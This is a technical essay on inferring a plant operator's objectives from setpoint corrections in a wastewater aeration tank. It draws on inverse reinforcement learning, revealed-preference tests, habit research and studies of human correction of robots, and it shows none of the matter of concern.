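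The number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of features, so Merker and colleagues first use a language model to shorten the list of features. A plant with thousands of signals would need to do the same. The researchers' method also assumes that the right feature is on the list, so it could not find a reason that no sensor records. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), which studies how a robot should follow up after this kind of detection, makes the same assumption and has the same limit.

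*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) instead uses a person's typed correction, such as a warning not to spill coffee on a laptop. Its system, FLEX, gives a language model the correction and the robot's current features, and the model judges whether those features cover the correction. If they don't, the model names a new feature and writes the code to calculate it. FLEX can also broaden a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, or drop one that no longer matters.

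In a simulated task where the robot needed only one new feature, FLEX scored 1.00, the maximum. The same language model scored 0.64 when it had to rewrite the whole feature list in one step. In a separate study, 12 people typed their own corrections and rated FLEX better at understanding their intent than two alternatives, one that could only add features and one that could only remove them. However, the researchers assigned the preferences that participants taught, such as keeping a candle away from paper, and a language model can easily guess these.

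The researchers say that FLEX relies on common sense and breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. A comment like "mixer off, solids settling" fits within GE's 80-character limit and would probably give such a system enough information, but "Keep at 3" would not. FLEX also assumes the comment is true, so a plausible excuse for a careless entry could lead it to add a feature as easily as a real constraint would.

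## What does a consistent log prove?

The confidence estimates so far compare corrections with a short list of objectives. An analyst can also test whether any objective of a given type could have produced the whole log. A pass is good evidence that the operator has such an objective only if an operator without one would probably have produced a log that fails.

### Simulated logs

One such test, the posterior predictive check, simulates logs from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. Suppose operator A's 20 corrections over five shifts are 2.0 mg/L sixteen times, and 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L twice each. The Boltzmann model with the ammonia objective and β = 2 predicts shares of 79%, 11% and 11%, so the fit looks excellent.

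To check the model, the analyst draws an objective and a β according to their probabilities given the log, simulates a log of 20 corrections under the same conditions, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst then picks a feature of the real log and counts how many simulated logs show it at least as strongly.

Timing is a better feature to check than the share of each setting, because the analyst has already fitted the model to the shares. The model treats corrections as independent, so the four departures from 2.0 should be scattered over the shifts. If they all fall on one shift, that counts against the model, because only 5 of the 4,845 ways of placing four departures among 20 corrections put them all there. Something probably happened on that shift that the model leaves out.

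With enough data, the standard models of choice tend to fail such comparisons. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data simulated from these models. But the check can find only the faults the analyst thought to look for. If A enters 2.0 out of habit and makes a few random slips, the simulated logs will look just like the real one.

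### Two nights at different tariffs

Inverse optimisation searches for an objective function that would make the operator's choices the best available. If no objective function does this for every choice, the leftover error is the smallest total amount by which the choices fall short of the best.

Suppose holding the invented tank at 1.5 mg/L for a night takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and holding it at 2.0 takes 1,080. Two nights have the same load but different tariffs. If the operator has a fixed trade-off between energy and ammonia risk, the lower risk at 2.0 is worth the same dollar amount, v, on both nights.

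| Price per kWh | Extra cost of 2.0 | Operator's choice | Implied value of v |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $8 | 1.5 | At most $8 |
| $0.30 | $24 | 2.0 | At least $24 |

No value of v fits both nights. If v were $10, the operator would have lost $2 on the cheap night by not buying the extra protection and $14 on the expensive night by buying it. The total loss is $16 for any v between $8 and $24 and higher for any other v, so the leftover error is $16.

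The $16 error is half of the $32 by which the operator's choices could change the bill. It is less than 4% of the two nights' total electricity bill of $424, so an analyst who divides the error by the whole bill will find that nearly every operator looks consistent.

The analyst also has to fix some of the costs in advance. Otherwise, setting them all to zero would make every choice equally good and reduce the error to zero. Using the real tariff prevents this here, but it assumes that the operator cares about the plant's electricity bill.

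The mistake may also be in the record. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts, for example in healthcare, can look suboptimal because the data omit something they saw. The paper calculates the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. For the operator's choices on the two nights to look optimal, the extra protection would have to be at least three times as valuable on the expensive night. An unlogged phone call about a tanker of industrial waste could easily explain that difference.

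### Cycles in choices

Economists can find the same contradiction without estimating v. If the operator had swapped the two settings, the tank would still have had one night at 1.5 and one at 2.0 under the same load, but the bill would have been $16 lower.

The choices form a cycle. The operator prefers saving $8 to the extra protection on the cheap night, but prefers the protection to saving $24 on the expensive night. Anyone who likes saving money prefers saving $24 to saving $8, so the cycle ranks each of the three options above itself.

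For a longer log with the same load throughout, a fixed trade-off requires that, for every sequence of shifts:

p₁(e₁ − e₂) + p₂(e₂ − e₃) + … + pₙ(eₙ − e₁) ≤ 0

Here p is the price of electricity on a shift and e is the energy used. Each term is the money the operator would have saved by using the next shift's setting instead. If the total is positive for any sequence, no fixed trade-off fits the log; otherwise, at least one does. When only the price of electricity varies, comparing pairs of shifts is enough. When the price of a treatment chemical also varies, a cycle of three or more shifts can have a positive total even if no pair of them does.

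The usual test in economics is looser. It concerns a shopper with a budget, who reveals a preference for A over B by choosing A when B costs no more. Afriat proved the central result in 1967. A shopper who maximises a continuous and increasing utility function could have made the choices if and only if they contain no cycle of revealed preferences that includes a strict one (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Economists call this condition the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *GARP for Kids* recounts that Varian proved a version in 1982 in which the utility function is also concave, so extra amounts of a good never become more valuable as the shopper gets more of it.

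GARP lets the value of a dollar change with the size of the budget, while the test for the aeration tank doesn't. Passing either test shows only that somebody with a stable objective could have produced the log.

### How easily a random log passes

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed comparing real choices with random ones. The analyst simulates people who choose at random from the same options. The test's power is the share of these simulated people who violate the condition.

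An operator who tosses a coin between 1.5 and 2.0 on the two nights above can produce four logs, and only one of them contains a cycle, so the coin passes 75% of the time. A longer log helps only if the tariff varies:

| Tariffs over ten shifts with the same load | Random logs that pass |
|---|---|
| The same on every shift | 100% |
| One tariff on nine shifts, another on the tenth | 50% |
| Two tariffs, five shifts each | 6% |
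| A different tariff on every shift | 1% |

If a plant pays a flat tariff, any log of corrections will pass the consistency test, even one covering ten years, because swapping settings between shifts never changes the bill.

Published studies concern shoppers and experiments rather than control rooms, and they also differ greatly in power. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), which used ten budgets for each type of problem, simulated choices passed between 23% and 68% of the time, depending on how the researchers generated them.

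Power can also differ between people in the same dataset. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) notes this for supermarket scanner data, where every shopper faces different budgets. Similarly, an operator who mostly works nights at a flat rate could look more consistent than a colleague who works through the afternoon price peaks, even if both choose the same way.

Operators make slips, and a single slip can create a cycle, so it's reasonable to tolerate a few. But tolerating slips lowers a test's power to detect random choices. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), random choices passed one of the tests 9% of the time with no errors allowed and 41% with two. Requiring them to pass every test of that kind cut the pass rate to 1.4%, even with two errors allowed.

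High power against random choice isn't enough to make a pass informative. Suppose A enters 2.0 on all ten shifts, at ten different tariffs. Settings chosen by coin flip would fail this test 99% of the time, but A passes and would pass at any tariffs, because swapping identical settings saves nothing. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes the Afriat Power Index, which reveals this problem. The index is the smallest change to the budgets that would create a violation, so a large value means a weak test. No change, however large, would create a violation in A's log.

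The analyst can also keep the real choices and randomise the prices. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) did this with Hungarian trade statistics and found that GARP often held even when prices were unrelated to consumption. For the aeration tank, the analyst would shuffle the ten tariffs between shifts. A's log passes after every shuffle, so its pass with the real tariffs is uninformative. If an operator used 2.0 on the five cheapest shifts and 1.5 on the five most expensive, only one shuffle in 252 would pass. That operator is very probably responding to the price, or to something that varies with it.

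### Different objectives behind the same log

Even this operator's objective is uncertain. Economists have studied this problem using dynamic discrete choice models to infer what people want from a series of choices, assuming they weigh present rewards against future ones. Choices look random because people respond to things the analyst can't see. Under the usual assumptions about these hidden influences, the choice probabilities have the same form as in the Boltzmann model.

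Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function can fit any behaviour perfectly if it sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. In the scattered log from earlier, the operator chose the four settings 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the time, and neither the ammonia objective nor the energy objective explained this well. With rewards of ln 0.3, ln 0.2, ln 0.2 and ln 0.3, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives exactly these percentages, but the rewards only restate what is in the log.

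More realistically, a log may not show whether an operator cares about the next shift. Suppose extra air costs $8 and prevents $20 of ammonia damage on the next shift. A cautious operator who gives the next shift 90% of the weight of this one values the prevented damage at $18, for a net gain of $10. A colleague ignores ammonia but likes running the blowers hard and values the extra air itself at $18. The colleague's net gain is also $10, so the two produce the same log.

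Rawat and Rust give the general rule. If r is a reward function, this one leads to the same choices:

new r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(next state)] − h(s)

Here s is the state of the plant, a is the action, γ is the weight on the next period (0.9 in the example), E is the expected value, and h is any function that assigns a number to each state. If h is minus the ammonia damage, the formula turns the cautious operator's reward into the colleague's, apart from a constant.

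The two objectives conflict once the plant changes. If a new filter removes the ammonia, the cautious operator would lose $8 by adding air, while the colleague would still gain $10. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) notes that most existing methods pick one of the rewards that fit and act as if it were right, and suggests calculating the worst-case loss instead. With the new filter, keeping the extra air could lose $8 and cutting it could lose $10, so a controller with only the old log risks at least $8 either way.

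Errors of judgement could also explain a consistent log. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fitted a standard model, which assumes unlimited attention, to simulated drivers with limited attention. The researchers let the model include a bonus for driving over ice, so it could explain a driver who overlooked an ice patch as one who wanted to cross it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when a person doesn't choose in the way a model assumes, fitting the model still produces a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily that person's own.

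Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a person's objective from the way they pursue it. This holds even if the controller watches the operator in many different environments. Whatever the controller does without further assumptions, some objective compatible with the log makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this either. The sensible explanation may be more complex than one with no goal, because it has to include how strong each bias is, such as how much an operator overreacts to last month's breach, while the other can just list what the operator does. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, with mostly qualitative support. Even if they're wrong, simplicity can't rule out the explanation that the operator wants the opposite and always fails.

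### Do modest assumptions help?

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has to rely on behaviour alone. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some assumptions. A few modest assumptions might be enough to learn the rest from data.

Skalse and Abate showed that, given unlimited data, a controller that uses the Boltzmann model will find the best action in every state as long as the operator takes that action more often than any other. The operator's mistakes can otherwise follow almost any pattern, and a wrong β does no harm. A wrong β was harmful in the earlier example because the controller had only ten corrections to learn from and only two objectives to choose between.

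This is less useful than it sounds, because if the best setting is always the most frequent one, the controller can copy that setting in each condition without inferring an objective. We learn an objective to use it when conditions change, but Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models guarantees that the learned objective will still be valid if the plant starts responding differently, even when the model of the operator is exactly right. The controller may also need to know the second-best setting, for example when a broken blower rules out 2.0. To rank all the alternatives correctly, it needs an operator who follows the Boltzmann formula exactly, apart from the value of β.

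Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found harsher results. They measure the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every way of running the plant identically. If the controller assumes a slightly wrong γ or model of how the plant responds, the error can reach about 0.5, which they call very large.

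Very different objectives can provably produce almost identical behaviour. For example, two operators who choose nearly at random, one leaning slightly towards more air and the other slightly towards less, will leave almost the same log. A small systematic error could then reverse the inferred objective.

However, these are worst cases over a huge range of objectives. Suppose the controller correctly infers that the cautious operator gains $10 from extra air, but assumes a γ of 0.8 instead of 0.9. It would estimate the prevented damage at $22.50 instead of $20, a tolerable error. Severe errors occur only when the objective has large rewards and penalties that cancel out under one γ but not under another, and real plant costs are unlikely to have this structure. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of objectives might avoid some of these problems, although the set must still contain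 the real objective.

Economists often add an anchor, an action in each state whose reward they assume they know. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit perfectly and still mispredict behaviour in new conditions. A controller uses an anchor if it assigns zero reward to the operator leaving its proposal alone. That value would be wrong for an operator who is too busy to make corrections.

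Observing how the same person acts in two sufficiently different environments can also identify their rewards, up to a constant. The new filter would provide a second environment. If the operator then stops adding air, they were probably adding it because of ammonia. But this works only if the operator adapts to the filter. An operator who keeps adding air out of habit would look like one who enjoys running the blowers, and telling them apart requires a behavioural test.

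### Which assumptions are credible in a plant?

We can safely assume the direction of some preferences. Operators want to avoid an ammonia breach and, all else being equal, would rather not waste power. These assumptions rule out explaining the log as the work of an operator who wants to pollute the river but fails on every shift.

The tariff test doesn't measure how much operators care. They don't pay the electricity bill, and some may never see the tariff. An operator who fails the test may still have a stable trade-off between ammonia and kilowatt-hours but no interest in what the electricity costs.

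It's also reasonable to assume that the most frequent setting is a good one when operators face the conditions often and see the results quickly. I'd trust this assumption for the oxygen level on an ordinary weekday, but not for a storm that each operator sees twice a year or for effects on the sludge that take weeks to appear. It also fails when an operator enters 2.2 to reach 1.8 sooner, or forgets to remove a clamp.

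The same distinction applies to beliefs. Dynamic discrete choice models often assume that people correctly predict the effects of their actions, and Rawat and Rust warn that methods that don't model the environment still make this assumption implicitly. An operator who thinks extra air lowers ammonia more than it does will seem to care more about ammonia than they really do.

If the aim is known, the analyst can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, who clearly want to win the game. The study inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from their choice of serves. A plant could do the same using simulator runs with a stated aim, which are also useful for measuring β.

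Analysts usually assume that behaviour is stable too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human error treats the person's way of choosing as fixed over time. That assumption is plausible for an experienced operator over a few weeks, but not for a trainee or anyone still getting used to a new controller.

A prediction made before conditions change tests these assumptions better than a fit to old data. Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which a model fitted to the control group accurately predicted the treatment group's behavior. A plant that is about to replace its flat tariff with hourly prices could fit a model to the old log and write down how much air it expects each operator to use at each price. The reward function that only restates the old log would predict no response to price. If operators cut the air at expensive hours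 by roughly as much as the fitted trade-off implies, the plant has evidence for that trade-off that the flat-tariff log could not provide.

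## When is a repeated adjustment a habit?

An operator who keeps adding air after a new filter has removed the ammonia may distrust the filter, like running the blowers hard, or simply be used to adding air at 19:00. Only the last is a habit. Psychologists use the word for an action that a cue triggers because of past repetition, whatever the person currently wants. They test for a habit by changing what the action achieves and seeing whether the person still does it.

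### How psychologists test for a habit

In an outcome devaluation test, the researcher makes a reward undesirable and then checks whether the animal still works for it. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, who trained animals to press a lever for a reward and then paired the reward with a drug that caused nausea. Animals with moderate training pressed less when they returned to the lever. They got no rewards during this test, because tasting the reward again could have taught them to stop. After much longer training, animals sometimes keep pressing, which suggests that the lever itself has come to trigger the action.

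A contingency degradation test leaves the reward attractive but breaks its link with the action. Researchers measure the link as:

ΔP = P(reward after acting) − P(reward without acting)

A habit should persist even when ΔP is negative, which means that acting makes the reward less likely.

In people, neither test has reliably shown that practice creates habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failed attempts, including one in which people practised avoiding an electric shock. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with the other test. Over three days, students practised pressing a key when they saw a shape, with 24 two-minute blocks for one shape and 6 for another. ΔP was 0.6 during training and −0.3 in the test, so pressing then made rewards less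 likely. The extra practice made no detectable difference in the largest experiment, with 147 people, where pressing fell from 0.91 times per second to 0.40 for the heavily practised shape and 0.38 for the other.

Some students kept pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still believed that pressing produced the reward. Their continued pressing isn't enough to show a habit, because someone who acts on an outdated belief is still pursuing a goal.

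Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, found a similar problem with the devaluation test. In earlier studies, most people who had eaten a snack until they were full kept pressing a key to earn more of it, perhaps because they wanted it for later. The researchers replaced the snack with money, so that pressing for the devalued outcome meant a loss. Of 107 people, 71 clearly adjusted. The other 36 adjusted less and rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant, so some had probably misunderstood the change. But the correlation between understanding and adjustment was only 0.32, so misunderstanding may not explain all of the persistence.

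Researchers have had more success eliciting habitual errors when they rush people. Molinero and colleagues describe a study in which these errors increased when people had 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare a response, but not when they had longer. Even this may depend on the method, since *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) reports different results from two kinds of test. An operator typing a setpoint normally has several seconds to think.

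These results show how easily a researcher can mistake a belief for a habit. An analyst who finds that an operator did not respond to a change in the plant should first check whether the operator knew about it. The results don't show that operators lack habits, because the participants pressed keys for only three days, while an operator may have spent twenty years in a control room.

### A stable taste or the pull of the last choice

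Economists have a similar problem in explaining repeat purchases. A shopper who buys the same coffee every week may like it best, or may buy it because they bought it last week. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, uses "true state dependence" for cases where the past choice itself affects the later one, and calls the dependence "spurious" if the pattern arises only because people differ in lasting ways that the data don't record.

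Heckman explains the difference with urns of red and black balls. Each person repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and drawing red means taking the action. If people start with different mixtures, someone who drew red last time is more likely to draw red next time, even though no draw affects any other. If everyone instead starts with the same mixture and each red draw adds more red balls to that person's urn, the past choice does affect the chance of the next one.

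Habit and preference are easy to confuse in a correction log. Suppose operator A raises the setpoint on 90% of shifts and operator B on 10%, and neither is influenced by what they did on their previous shift. If they work equally often, the pooled log shows that an operator who raised the setpoint on one shift does so again on their next shift 82% of the time, compared with 18% after a shift without a raise. The difference between the operators produces this entire gap, though it looks like a strong effect of the previous choice.

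Heckman's remedy is to give each person their own baseline and look for an effect of past choices within that person's record. In data on married women's employment, having worked before still made women past their childbearing years more likely to work now. Methods that accounted poorly for differences between women "dramatically" overstated this effect.

The remedy needs long records. Across many operators with five shifts each and no pull, a simple regression with personal baselines would estimate the pull at about −0.25 on average, as if each raise made the next one less likely. The bias arises because the regression estimates each operator's baseline from the same few shifts it uses to estimate the pull. In *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019) study a related bias that comes from how a model treats the start of the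 record. Plant logs have this problem too, because they usually begin long after the operators' routines did.

A slow change in the plant can also produce corrections that look like a habit. In another of Heckman's examples, someone swaps a few balls at random after every draw, whatever the result. Neighbouring draws then resemble each other more than distant ones. Corrections would show the same pattern if air diffusers gradually clogged and nobody recorded their condition.

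*State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) found that inertia in supermarket brand choices remained after flexible adjustments for personal taste, and that tastes drifting over time didn't cause it. But *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* (Kong, Dubé and Daljord, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, a record of choices is always compatible with past choices having no effect on later ones. With some mild assumptions and added information such as prices, it could show only that past choices accounted for between 10.8% and 72.2% of purchases across the products studied.

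Temporary discounts help separate habit from preference because they can push a shopper to another brand. If the shopper stays with that brand after the discount ends, the last choice probably affects the next one. A broken blower that limits the oxygen to 1.6 mg/L for a week provides a similar test in a plant. After the repair, an operator with a stable preference for 2.0 mg/L should return to it at once, while one who follows the last setting may stay near 1.6. But an operator may also stay there after learning during that week that 1.6 is enough.

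The economists' method can miss a fully formed habit. An operator who adds 0.5 at 19:00 on every shift, whatever happened on the previous one, looks in the data like someone with a stable preference. The analyst has to change the cue or the outcome, as psychologists do, to detect the habit.

### Looking for habits in the correction log

A habitual adjustment should follow its cue more closely than it follows the state of the plant. If A adds 0.5 at the start of every shift, the analyst can check whether the addition is smaller when the load is light. Timing alone is weak evidence, because operators are generally busier at the start of a shift. The load also follows the clock on most days, so the most useful days to check are holidays and storms, when it often doesn't. Even an adjustment made at a fixed time can be sensible. If the heavy load usually arrives at 20:00 and the tank takes an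 hour to respond, 19:00 is a good time to add air.

The closest equivalent of devaluation is to see whether a correction stops when its purpose is already met. The new filter makes this test possible, but an operator may continue because nobody mentioned the filter, because they don't trust it, or because the air also keeps the solids suspended. Molinero and colleagues asked participants after every block how far their action produced or prevented the reward. Similarly, a plant could ask A at the end of a shift what the ammonia would have been without the extra air. If A says it would have been the same, can think of no other benefit and still adds air the next day, the correction is much more likely to be a habit. Asking before the correction would be a mistake because it could interrupt the habit.

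A correction can also stop working. When the blowers are already at full speed, raising the setpoint from 1.5 to 2.0 adds no air. An operator who raises it anyway isn't necessarily acting out of habit, because the entry does no harm and will take effect once the load falls. Molinero and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which pressing a key has no penalty. Continuing to press is then the best strategy if it brings any benefit at all, so they made pressing harmful in their test. Corrections that waste power or upset the sludge are therefore more informative about habit than harmless ones.

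Power prices can provide evidence against a habit. If the price rises at irregular times and an operator uses less air whenever it does, the operator isn't following a fixed routine. If the price rises at 17:00 every day, cutting the air at 17:00 could still be a routine. A lack of response to price is much weaker evidence for a habit, since some operators may never see the price.

The hardest habits to recognise are those that began as sound responses to a fault. One example is the operator who kept compensating for a weak blower after the plant had replaced it. For months before the replacement, the corrections protected against ammonia. Those months provide good evidence of that objective, so a model fitted to the whole log would also apply it to the later period, when the corrections no longer helped. It's better to split the log at the replacement date and check whether the corrections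 changed.

If nothing did, the operator may still have a reason. Perhaps the old blower failed intermittently and they don't trust the new one yet. Operators who joined after the repair are a useful comparison, although they may have copied the correction from colleagues. An offset common to a whole crew needs a different analysis.

### Moving the proposed setpoint

Most of these tests depend on events that the analyst can't control. A plant can run a more informative test by changing the controller's proposal. In the aeration tank, the controller proposes 1.5 mg/L and A normally raises it to 2.0, which fits both a target of 2.0 and a routine of adding 0.5. If the controller proposes 1.8 under the same conditions, an operator with the target needs to add only 0.2, while an operator with the routine ends at 2.3.

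Several other explanations are possible:

| Reason for the correction | Final setpoint after a proposal of 1.5 | Final setpoint after a proposal of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A target of 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A routine of typing 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A routine of adding 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| A deliberate margin of 0.5 above the controller's estimate | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| A target of 2.0, with gaps of up to 0.25 tolerated | 2.0 | 1.8 |

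The result can be summarised as a slope:

slope = change in average final setpoint ÷ change in proposal

A slope of 0 suggests that the operator sets a fixed value, and a slope of 1 suggests that they add a fixed amount to the proposal. An operator who ends at 2.15 has a slope of 0.5, perhaps because they switch between the two rules, or because they take the higher proposal as a sign that the tank needs more air.

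The test doesn't need much data. With A's standard deviation of 0.20, a single entry of 2.3 favours the fixed addition over the fixed target by odds of about 3 to 1. Four independent entries averaging 2.3 raise the odds to 90 to 1. The entries should come from several shifts with similar loads so that they are independent. The plant also shouldn't run the test for long, since 2.3 is above the range that Lawrence Berkeley gives as typical.

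An operator who ends at 2.3 may be thinking carefully. If the controller's proposals normally rise with the load, and A has learned that they are always a bit low, then adding 0.5 to each one is a reasonable rule. To check, the plant could tell A that the proposal was raised for a test and the load hasn't changed. An operator using a deliberate margin should then go back to 2.0, while one with a routine may still end at 2.3. But the announcement could also make an operator with a routine stop and think, so the analyst should first look at the entries made without it.

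An operator who ends at 2.0 may just as easily be typing a familiar number out of habit as aiming for a real target. Changing the proposal can't distinguish the two, and neither can the Boltzmann model, which gives a rigid routine a high β. Telling them apart requires a test in which 2.0 is no longer useful.

Molinero and colleagues warn that frequent changes probably keep people thinking about what they are doing, and they criticise earlier studies for this. Varying the proposal every shift would give more data but would run this risk. A single change that lasts for a few weeks, starting on a different date for each operator, would be less disruptive. The different start dates would also keep a change in the weather from looking like a change in everyone's behaviour.

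### Reacting to random variation

Some corrections follow the plant's state closely and still do harm. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel onto a target. If you leave the funnel over the target, the marbles scatter around it with a variance of σ². If you move the funnel after every drop to cancel the last miss, for example 2 cm left after a marble lands 2 cm too far right, the variance doubles.

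To see why, call the random part of each drop ε. After a drop, this rule always leaves the funnel at −ε, so the next marble lands at:

next landing point = new ε − old ε

The two random parts are independent, so their variances add to 2σ². An operator who cancels a fraction k of each miss gets a variance of 2σ² ÷ (2 − k), which is 1.33σ² if k is one half.

Suppose that daily ammonia readings in the tank have a standard deviation of 0.5 mg/L even though nothing in the plant is changing. An operator who adjusts the air enough to cancel each deviation raises the standard deviation to about 0.71 mg/L. The corrections match the readings perfectly, so they don't look like a habit, and a controller would infer a clear objective from them. The operator does want to keep the ammonia steady, but a controller that copied the corrections would make it less steady.

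The variance increases further if the operator and the controller both respond to the same reading. If each cancels three quarters of the deviation, the combined correction k is 1.5 and the variance is four times what it would be if both left the tank alone. If each cancels all of it, k is 2 and the variance grows without limit.

When operators over-adjust, a high reading tends to be followed by a low one. If the readings would otherwise vary independently, cancelling each deviation in full gives successive readings a correlation of −0.5 instead of zero. A badly tuned automatic controller can produce the same alternation. Adjusting is also right if the process really does drift. The plant could leave the setpoint alone on randomly chosen days, within safe limits, and see whether the ammonia varies less.

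The plant evidence in this case is only suggestive. Cox's Crew 2 repeatedly changed a reactor feed, but counting the changes doesn't show whether the crew was reacting to noise or the feed needed adjusting. The unstable oxygen at Davis is also inconclusive, because the flow there really did vary.

### A model that expects people to repeat themselves

The standard Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best option as an independent random error. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the model is given the person's goal of getting to work quickly, it still predicts route B on the fifth day, because the earlier walks don't affect its prediction.

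Their alternative assumes that a person chooses a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, and then sticks to it:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but someone may still follow a slightly bad policy every day. After each action, the model uses Bayes' rule to update each policy's probability.

A simplified version for the aeration tank shows the effect. It assumes that operators want an ammonia margin, for which 2.0 is ideal, and that each has a usual setting, which they enter 90% of the time. The other three settings share the remaining 10%. With the starting probabilities from the earlier table for β = 2, the chance that 2.5 is an operator's usual setting is 10.6%. The predicted probability that the next entry is 2.5 starts at 13%, then rises to 69% after one such entry and 89% after two. In the standard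 model with the same β, it would stay at 10.6%.

Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network to turn a list of random numbers into a policy, and reward it for producing policies that are both good and varied. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated runs to predict a person's next action from their past ones. Neither step needs human data if the reward is known.

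They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens, although it adapted to each player within a single game of under three minutes.

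An artificial partner trained with the new model also cooperated better than one trained with the standard model. However, this test used a simulated person, and giving the partner a memory of that person's earlier actions made little difference. So the benefit may have come mostly from training with a wider range of plausible people rather than from adapting to the person it was working with.

Laidlaw and Dragan assumed they knew the reward, which is the important limitation for corrections. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known won't recover the right reward when it is unknown. They expect their model to do better, but leave this for future work.

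One likely benefit is that repetition would count for less. In the broken-mixer example, treating ten entries of 3.0 as separate decisions gave the ammonia objective odds of about 10⁵² to one over the energy objective. If the ten entries are counted as one repeated decision, the odds are about 160,000 to one.

But both objectives were wrong in that example, and the new model could make the error harder to notice. It would learn to predict 3.0 very well and treat it as the operator's consistent mistake, when the operator was keeping the solids from sinking.

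### When people correct, and what silence means

Every test so far uses the corrections operators make. Most of the time they make none, and a controller may treat this as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied when people correct a robot. Each of 60 people watched a robot arm place 64 coloured shapes into holes and could push it whenever they chose. The robot was set to succeed on 25% of attempts for half of the people and 75% for the other half.

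People corrected the better robot earlier, unless its movements hid where it was going. When its movements made the goal obvious, they stepped in with 16% of the path left on average, compared with 4% for the worse robot. The researchers, who had expected people to trust the better robot and wait longer, suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard. The test treated corrections by the same person as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the small p-values imply. It still suggests that the threshold for a correction depends on the machine's past performance.

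If operators behave the same way, they may start correcting smaller errors as a controller improves. The number of corrections could then stay the same even though the controller's proposals got better.

The results on missed errors are harder to interpret:

| Measure | Robot set to succeed 25% of the time | Robot set to succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
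| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that were failures, as reported | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| The same share, calculated from the first two rows | 26% | 1% |

The last two rows should roughly agree. For the worse robot, people missed 11.3% of the failures, which is 8.5% of all attempts. They left alone 98% of the successes, which is 24.5% of all attempts. So about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts should have been failures, not 4.1%.

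One possible explanation is that the two groups' labels were swapped in this part of the analysis. The calculation would then give about 9% for the worse robot and 4% for the better one, close to the reported 7.1% and 4.1% with their labels swapped as well. People would also have missed more of the better robot's failures, as the researchers had originally predicted. Confirming this would require the raw data.

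Silence was weaker evidence of approval for the less competent robot in Wang and colleagues' study, mainly because that robot failed much more often. Their rates of missed and unnecessary corrections support this with or without the swap, although they advise treating silence as less reliable when the robot is highly competent. Engineers should therefore be especially careful about letting a new controller learn from uncorrected proposals while it is still making many poor ones.

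The timing of a correction also carries some information. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same task. Only 6.5% of the data came from corrections in the first 70% of the robot's path, and many people waited until the end. A model with seven features of the robot's movement predicted the corrections better than one that used only the Boltzmann measure of path efficiency. The paper concludes that people respond to the history of the movement and not just its current state, but both models had access to that history, so the comparison mainly shows that seven features predict better than one.

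Timing improved the robot's estimate of the person's goal when that estimate was based on the first moment of a push, except when the data included the latest corrections. It added nothing once the release point was known, because people usually let go close to the goal. A typed setpoint is more like the end of a push. If A enters 2.0, the timing adds little information about the value A wants, but it may help explain what prompted the entry.

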